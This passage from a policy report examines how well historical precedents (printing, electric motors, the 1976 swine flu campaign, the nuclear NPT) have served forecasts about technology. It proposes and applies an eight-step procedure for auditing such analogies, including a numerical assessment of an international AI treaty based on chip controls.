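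| Governments should leave the internet unregulated | Print | Evidence is mixed |

Dewar called his picture of 2010 "very conservative" because he wanted only to show that the network would be large enough to matter. His estimate of 30 percent of households was correct as a minimum, and the argument he built on it survived. But anyone who had used 30 percent as a best guess would have missed more than half of the households that came online.

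The clearest failure is Dewar's flat prediction that copyright would not work on networks. For some years he seemed to be right. Napster, a service for sharing music files, appeared in 1999, and American revenue from recorded music fell by about half over the next fifteen years. Revenue then recovered as people paid for streaming services, which depend on licences from copyright holders. Online infringement is still widespread, but copyright holders still collect large sums. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

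His best insight was the idea of a reference work that many people would write together, with links between its parts and constant corrections from readers. Wikipedia began three years later. The idea is not in the table because he presented it as something networks made possible, not as a prediction. He reached it by asking how print had changed the way people updated knowledge, and how a network would change it. The precedent seems to have been more useful for finding a question than for estimating a quantity.

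Dewar's broadest forecasts are difficult to score because little evidence could count against them. Every important technology has unintended consequences, and nobody can add them up and compare them with the intended ones. If the effects of the internet had been obvious by 2010, he could have replied that the deeper ones were still to come. A forecaster might easily have made the same three predictions without knowing anything about the history of printing.

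Dewar's advice on regulation relied more heavily on history. He argued that the countries that regulated printing least had gained the most, and that great Islamic empires had suppressed it until the nineteenth century. Kathryn Schwartz later found no decree behind the usual story of an Ottoman ban, so part of his historical evidence was doubtful. Events since 1998 do not settle whether his advice was right. The United States regulated the internet lightly and its companies came to dominate much of the world, but China censored it heavily and also built some of the world's largest internet companies. In a later chapter, *The cultural consequences of printing and the internet*, Dewar and Ang returned to the comparison and described policymaking at its best as "more art than science".

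### The tournament of 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 3 percent.

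Those forecasts will take most of a century to check, but 38 of the 172 questions had earlier answers. Four were about AI milestones, three of them scores on tests of language models and one a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

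| AI milestone | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On each question, the specialists gave the actual result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent. A more cautious estimate is about 3 to 1, the typical ratio for a single question.

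Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the forecasts made them much more accurate, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

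Forecasters' written arguments give some support to the idea that reliance on base rates caused the misses on AI. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that some participants thought the case for rapid progress relied too much on the recent past and too little on the longer view. In Hadshar's companion summary on risk, participants cite the poor record of earlier predictions about advanced AI. Forecasters who expected low figures for the cost of the largest AI training run argued that costs had stayed around $10 million for several years and that faster growth could not last. In 2023 Sam Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

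Both groups expected too much progress on the climate questions, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. A general habit of expecting little change can't explain these errors.

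In both fields, however, the superforecasters stayed closer to the status quo than the specialists did. This made them less wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture and more wrong about AI. Such caution would help on most questions and fail when a field changed quickly, which roughly matches the scores. It probably explains part of the gap between the two groups, but less of the specialists' own underestimates.

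The outside view could also have led a forecaster to expect faster progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on the MATH benchmark in June 2022. Forecasters expected about 13 percent, and the result was 50 percent. Anyone who entered the 2022 tournament could have treated this as evidence that people tended to underestimate progress on such tests. The trouble was therefore more the choice of record than the use of past cases. Forecasters could draw on a long record of people predicting advanced AI too early or a short record of people underestimating language models.

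The short-run scores do not show whose estimates of catastrophe to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant relationship between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views of any long-term risk. Some long-run answers were also inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, but only a 3 percent chance that it would do so before 2100, even though that period includes the first. A difference of one percentage point between such small estimates should carry little weight.

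Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews predictions by 421 people, most of whom expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2040. Their median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7. Their forecast was too high for a coding test (88 percent, against an actual score of 80.9) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62 percent, against 82). Some forecasters who underestimated the cybersecurity score had relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending the trend in earlier scores.

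They were much worse at predicting revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many forecasters thought revenue had been doubling or tripling each year and assumed it would do so again, but Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 4.8 times. The survey drew on readers of an AI newsletter, so it doesn't show what most experts believed. But even people who expected unusually fast progress in AI underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

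### Electric motors and the spread of AI

The usual precedent for expecting slow economic effects is the electric motor. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, addressed the puzzle of why the widespread use of computers did not seem to be raising measured productivity. David pointed out that Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half of it until about 1920.

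David blamed the delay on how factories were set up. A steam engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. This required new factories and new habits, and few owners would scrap a working plant to make the change. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the new motors.

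David's analogy produced one fairly good forecast. He suggested that computers, too, would raise productivity once firms had reorganised around them. American productivity growth averaged about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, and nearly twice that from 1995 to 2004. However, David gave no date, and growth slowed again after that decade.

Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, applies the same reasoning to AI. He cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam did little for British productivity before 1830 because the industries that used it were a small part of the economy. But Kishtainy reports that computers raised productivity faster than steam had, and he expects AI to do so faster still, though without the spectacular growth that enthusiasts predict. Shrinking delays across three technologies are weak evidence for any particular delay in a fourth.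 The length of each delay also depends on the chosen start date, which for AI could be 1956, when researchers founded the field, or 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the adoption of those products, which they think can go no faster than people and organisations can change. They expect large economic effects to take decades even if laboratories keep producing better models.

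AI capabilities have improved quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and estimated that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. Someone who used the electric motor to predict slow progress in AI capabilities would have been badly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor did not make that prediction, so METR's results do not refute them.

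Evidence on economic effects is closer to what they expected. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Besides writing code, somebody has to decide what to build, review and test the code, and find users.

A simple calculation shows how such a bottleneck works. Suppose that coding takes a share s of the work behind a release, that AI multiplies its speed by 2.8, and that nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

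1/(1 − s + s/2.8)

A factor of 1.3 implies that s is about 0.36. On these assumptions, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only about 56 percent, because the other 64 percent of the work would take as long as before. The 180 percent figure is an upper estimate and the steps overlap in practice, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

The electric motor may stop being a good precedent because a motor could not redesign the factory around itself, whereas AI systems can already help review and test code. If they took over most of that work, the bottleneck in the calculation would move or disappear, except where the work is physical or the law requires a person to take responsibility. Kishtainy makes a similar point about the wider economy, much of which consists of jobs like cutting hair and looking after toddlers.

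Any verdict on the slow-diffusion forecast is therefore provisional. The forecast fits the gap between coding and releases, but fits less well with revenue that grew almost fivefold in a year. Both findings can be true, because revenue measures what customers pay, not what they gain. Four years after ChatGPT is also too early to judge a claim about decades. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy suddenly in the 2030s could also have predicted modest effects in 2026, so the likelihood ratio between the two views is probably close to 1.

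### Too few scores

The short-range evidence moderately supports comparing a new case with several close ones, especially when there is a full record of how they turned out. There is too little long-range evidence to show whether historical analogies make forecasts about technology better or worse. Dewar, David and the tournament's participants made only a handful of forecasts that can be scored, and several of those depend on one another. They are also prominent forecasts rather than a random sample.

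Detecting even a fairly large benefit from analogies would take many forecasts. If analogies made people right 60 percent of the time on questions where guessing would make them right half the time, a researcher would need nearly 200 independent forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting, and recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones to add more. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and AI specialists 9 percent.

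## Rules for using historical precedents in AI strategy

Strategists have so few scores to learn from that they have to take their rules partly from practice. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May taught legislators, ambassadors and military officers at Harvard. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, these students knew surprisingly little history but constantly used it to support decisions they already favoured. Neustadt and May published their advice for such people in *Thinking in Time* in 1986.

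### Swine flu and the memory of 1918

Neustadt and May ask officials to first separate what they know, what is unclear, and what they presume, and then list how the past case resembles and differs from the present one. The American swine flu campaign of 1976, one of their own cases, shows why these steps are needed.

Early in 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain of flu that resembled the virus scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that blood tests suggested the strain had infected more than 200 soldiers. Other estimates ran to 500. Nobody found it spreading among people anywhere else. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, wrote a memorandum warning of a "strong possibility" of a widespread epidemic and recommending vaccination for the entire population. President Gerald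 Ford approved the $134 million plan. According to CAFE, he later said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

No pandemic came. According to History News Network's *Lessons From a Plague That Wasn't*, officials stopped the vaccinations after two months, following reports that 500 people had developed a paralysing nerve disease after the injection and that more than 30 of them had died.

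Sorting the beliefs of March 1976 by Neustadt and May's method gives roughly this:

| | Swine flu, March 1976 |
|---|---|
| Known | A new strain had passed between soldiers at one camp, and one had died |
| Unclear | Whether it would spread, and how severe it would be |
| Presumed | A new strain always brings a pandemic, and a second outbreak would leave too little time to vaccinate |

The belief that new strains always bring pandemics rested on three well-recorded cases, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. This was a biased sample, because a strain that infected one army camp in 1930 and then died out would probably have escaped notice. The situation also differed from 1918 in important ways, since doctors now had antibiotics, which would reduce deaths, and the virus had caused only mild illness when they last saw it in the 1920s. Yet Krause (2006), in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*,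 writes that the spectre of 1918 "loomed large".

When the CDC's advisers met to discuss the vaccine, Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked what evidence would make them change course, and whether it would matter if every new case were mild or if nobody outside Fort Dix caught the disease. He never got an answer. Neustadt and May recommend asking "Alexander's question" routinely, because it forces people to say which past experience they are relying on.

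### A procedure for AI precedents

The procedure below is this report's own. It combines Neustadt and May's advice with the four links.

1. State what the precedent is for. A forecast needs all four links. The other uses that Hatz describes need less: a concept may need none of them, a warning needs a sound record and cause, and one genuine success is enough to put an option on the table.

2. Write the claim as a mechanism, saying who does what and why the outcome follows. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Harry Truman thought of the aggressors of the 1930s. That comparison supported driving the invaders back over the border, which Neustadt and May approved of. It gave no reason to go on and conquer the North, but Truman tried to do so and brought China into the war.

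3. Read the strongest critic who has worked on the period, and note which link the criticism concerns. Textbooks still repeat Lynn White's account of the stirrup half a century after specialists rejected it.

4. Give each link a range of credences, assuming that the earlier links hold. Words hide disagreement. Most of the CDC's advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20 percent, but they did not argue about those figures at the meeting, and the president read only of a strong possibility.

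5. Fix the rule for choosing cases, including their dates, before looking at how they ended, and count technologies that people restrained, abandoned or failed to build. McGeorge Bundy's 1965 memorandum on Vietnam used the French position in 1954, when France had half a million troops there and was close to defeat. Neustadt and May point out that 1950 or 1951 would have been a fairer match for a country just entering the war.

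6. Find a precedent that points the other way and put it through the same steps. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* reports Neustadt and May's view that several analogies often serve better than a single hackneyed one. In a passage that Obsidian Rook's *ALLURING_ANALOGS* (2015) quotes, they warn that some analogies are so familiar that "attachment develops unnoticed".

7. Name an observation about present AI that would show the mechanism at work, and one that would count against it. This is Alexander's question, asked of a precedent.

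8. Where direct evidence about AI exists, let it outweigh the precedent. A measurement of AI does not depend on what happened in 1946 or on whether the same mechanism applies to software. Precedents keep more of their weight on questions about decades, where the direct evidence is thin.

### Auditing the argument for an AI treaty

One could argue that few states built nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so a treaty would keep the number of frontier AI developers small. This argument makes a forecast, so every step from the precedent to the conclusion must hold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) uses precedents to support a weaker claim. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development, and discusses earlier agreements to show that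 governments can put such a plan into effect. This does not prove that the plan would work.

The argument needs a mechanism. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. A government that refused this oversight would be unable to train a leading model.

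This version shows that the original argument compares different things. The nuclear record counts states, but most frontier AI developers are companies, and several are in the same country. An import rule would not by itself stop another American company from becoming a frontier developer. The forecast therefore needs a definite outcome, which here is that ten years after such a treaty takes effect, no more than ten developers worldwide are within a year of the best model.

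Let p0, the probability of that outcome if the precedent fails, be 0.4. It should not be very low, because cost alone may keep the number small. Belfield expects the largest training runs of 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Let p1, the probability if the precedent holds, be 0.8.

The record is the easiest link, because hardly anyone disputes which countries have nuclear weapons. The cause is less certain. The claim that the treaty was one important cause of restraint keeps the central value of 0.7 already suggested, with a range from 0.5 to 0.8.

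Some facts about chips support applying the nuclear precedent to AI. According to Belfield, each of the goods that nuclear suppliers have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. But he accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

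Scher and colleagues' proposed limits show how quickly this could matter. They would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and would allow nobody to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. By a rough calculation, 16 such chips running at half their rated speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations. Suppose that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A cheat starting a year later would need eight months for the same result, and one starting a year after that would need less than three. Inspectors would have to search for ever smaller clusters. Because of this, t, the credence that the mechanism works for AI, gets a wide range in the table, which varies one link at a time and keeps the others at their central values:

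| Link | Range | Central value | Rise in the forecast (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record (r) | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.97 | 8.0 to 8.3 |
| Cause (c) | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.8 to 9.3 |
| Transfer (t) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.7 to 13.6 |

With all three links at their central values, the product rct is about 0.20, and the weighting formula raises the forecast from 40 to about 48 percent. The rise is about 2 points with every link at its lowest value and about 16 with every link at its highest. Someone who sets c at 0.2 because their argument needs the treaty to have been the main cause should also raise the forecast by only about 2 points. Of the three links, the transfer matters most by a wide margin.

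People cite the NPT because it is the treaty that seems to have worked, and this selection biases p1. A fairer rule would include every multilateral treaty since 1900 that bans or limits a weapon. These include the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021. The Soviet Union signed the first and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Lederer (2026), in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, reports that 75 countries have committed to the second, but all nine nuclear powers boycotted its first review conference, which met in the week before 5 December 2026. Both treaties suggest that 0.8 is too high for p1. Lowering it to 0.6 halves the central rise, to about 4 points.

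A different precedent suggests that the treaty might never exist. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, argues that past arms control succeeded only between equals, or when one side decided it could not win and accepted worse terms. The exception makes his rule hard to refute, since almost any unequal agreement would fit it. His stronger evidence is his report that American policymakers want to extend their lead over China to as much as two years before negotiating. In October 2026 President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite Xi summit progress* (2026). The nuclear model is also under strain, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February with no successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways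 to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). All this lowers the chance that governments will sign an AI treaty, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a signed treaty would work, which is what the audit estimates.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which also provides some direct evidence on whether denying chips keeps developers away from the frontier. If it does, Chinese models should fall further behind as the controls take effect. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper on how such agreements might end, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. Mahmood puts the present gap at six to twelve months. He also reports that China produces about 4 percent as much AI computing power as the United States, and that most of what it uses comes from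 smuggled chips or American chips it uses remotely.

Chinese developers would therefore still count as frontier developers under the definition above after four years of controls, which is a reason to put t in the lower half of its range. This evidence is not conclusive, because the gap might have been smaller without the controls, and a treaty that China had joined would bring inspectors, which export controls do not. But it concerns the same chips and some of the same buyers, so it should count for more than anything in the nuclear record. Better figures on smuggling would improve the forecast more than further research on the history of the NPT.

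### Scarce evidence and invented numbers

One objection to these rules is that they exclude the only evidence available. Nobody has governed a technology like advanced AI before, so strategists who use only precedents that are accurately recorded, causally well understood, applicable to AI and fairly selected may have none left.

However, the procedure discards very little. In the audit, the nuclear precedent still moved the forecast by several points and produced a list of things to investigate, including smuggling and the size of hidden clusters. The objection is also weaker the more AI differs from the past, because we can then learn less about it from any past case. There is also evidence besides precedents, such as the record of chip controls.

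The objection is stronger when people apply the rules unevenly. Bundy carefully listed the differences from a French defeat, but nobody in Truman's circle did the same for the 1930s. A strategist could use these eight steps to reject unwelcome precedents and accept the others unexamined, and would then be worse informed than someone with no rules at all. The same standard should apply to arguments that cite no history, since a chain of reasoning about future AI also has uncertain links.

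The other objection is that invented credences make a guess look like a measurement. The officials who ran the swine flu programme felt this strongly. In *Reflections*, a chapter of their 1978 report on the affair, Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg write that Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic.

Neustadt and Fineberg think the refusal to give a probability did harm. Numbers make experts' judgments easier to compare, and two experts who give different numbers have to explain why. Without a number, Ford could not tell in July whether the risk had changed since March. Months had passed with no new outbreak, but his advisers still told him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, which would have been just as true after a year without a case.

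False precision is still a danger. People still repeat the odds of three in a million that Pearl Buck attached to the first atomic test, despite doubts about them. A strategist should therefore publish the range and the reasons along with the central figure, and check whether the decision changes anywhere within the range. If it does, people need to know that the decision depends on a guess; otherwise, the exact number is unimportant. When experts won't give numbers, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend Alexander's question as the next best option.

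### When a weak precedent is enough

A precedent that barely moves a forecast can still change a decision. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a share f of a loss L, which otherwise happens with probability q. On average it pays for itself if

q·f·L > C

so the break-even probability is C/(f·L). Take a register of advanced chips, which Belfield proposes as an early step towards his agreement. Imagine that it costs $1 billion and would prevent 1 percent of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The break-even probability is then 1 percent.

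Now suppose that a forecaster would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 percent without any precedent, and at 30 percent if a certain precedent were fully sound. With rct at only 0.05, the forecast becomes

0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 0.02

or 2 percent. The forecaster is 95 percent sure that the precedent fails somewhere, but should pay for the register because of it. The same precedent would not justify a measure that cost $100 billion and prevented 10 percent of the loss, because the break-even probability would be 10 percent.

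Ford's decision to err on the side of caution made sense for part of the swine flu programme. Manufacturers had to order eggs at once to have vaccine ready before the next flu season. Injecting more than 200 million people was a separate decision with no such deadline, but Sencer had combined the two. Neustadt and Fineberg would have separated them and set a trigger for the injections that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

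Waiting for a trigger before acting works only if the response is faster than the danger. Sencer's staff argued against waiting because a vaccine takes two weeks to give immunity, and in that time flu can spread through a city and travel on by air. Some of the programme's critics in the states later replied that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak, but it is unclear whether that would have been fast enough.

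For AI, this favours starting early on slow, cheap measures, such as registering chips and testing inspection methods, and delaying expensive ones, such as a cap on training, until a predefined trigger is met. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring will become harder as chips spread, so a government that waits for a trigger before counting them may no longer be able to.

Any assessment of a precaution has to include the harm it might do. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement could leak sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian governments. A one-in-fifty chance of serious abuse deserves the same attention as a one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe, even if the only evidence for the abuse is another weak precedent. A government that accepted every billion-dollar precaution with some historical case behind it could soon be spending hundreds of billions, so it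 should compare the precautions with one another and start with those that prevent the most expected harm per dollar.
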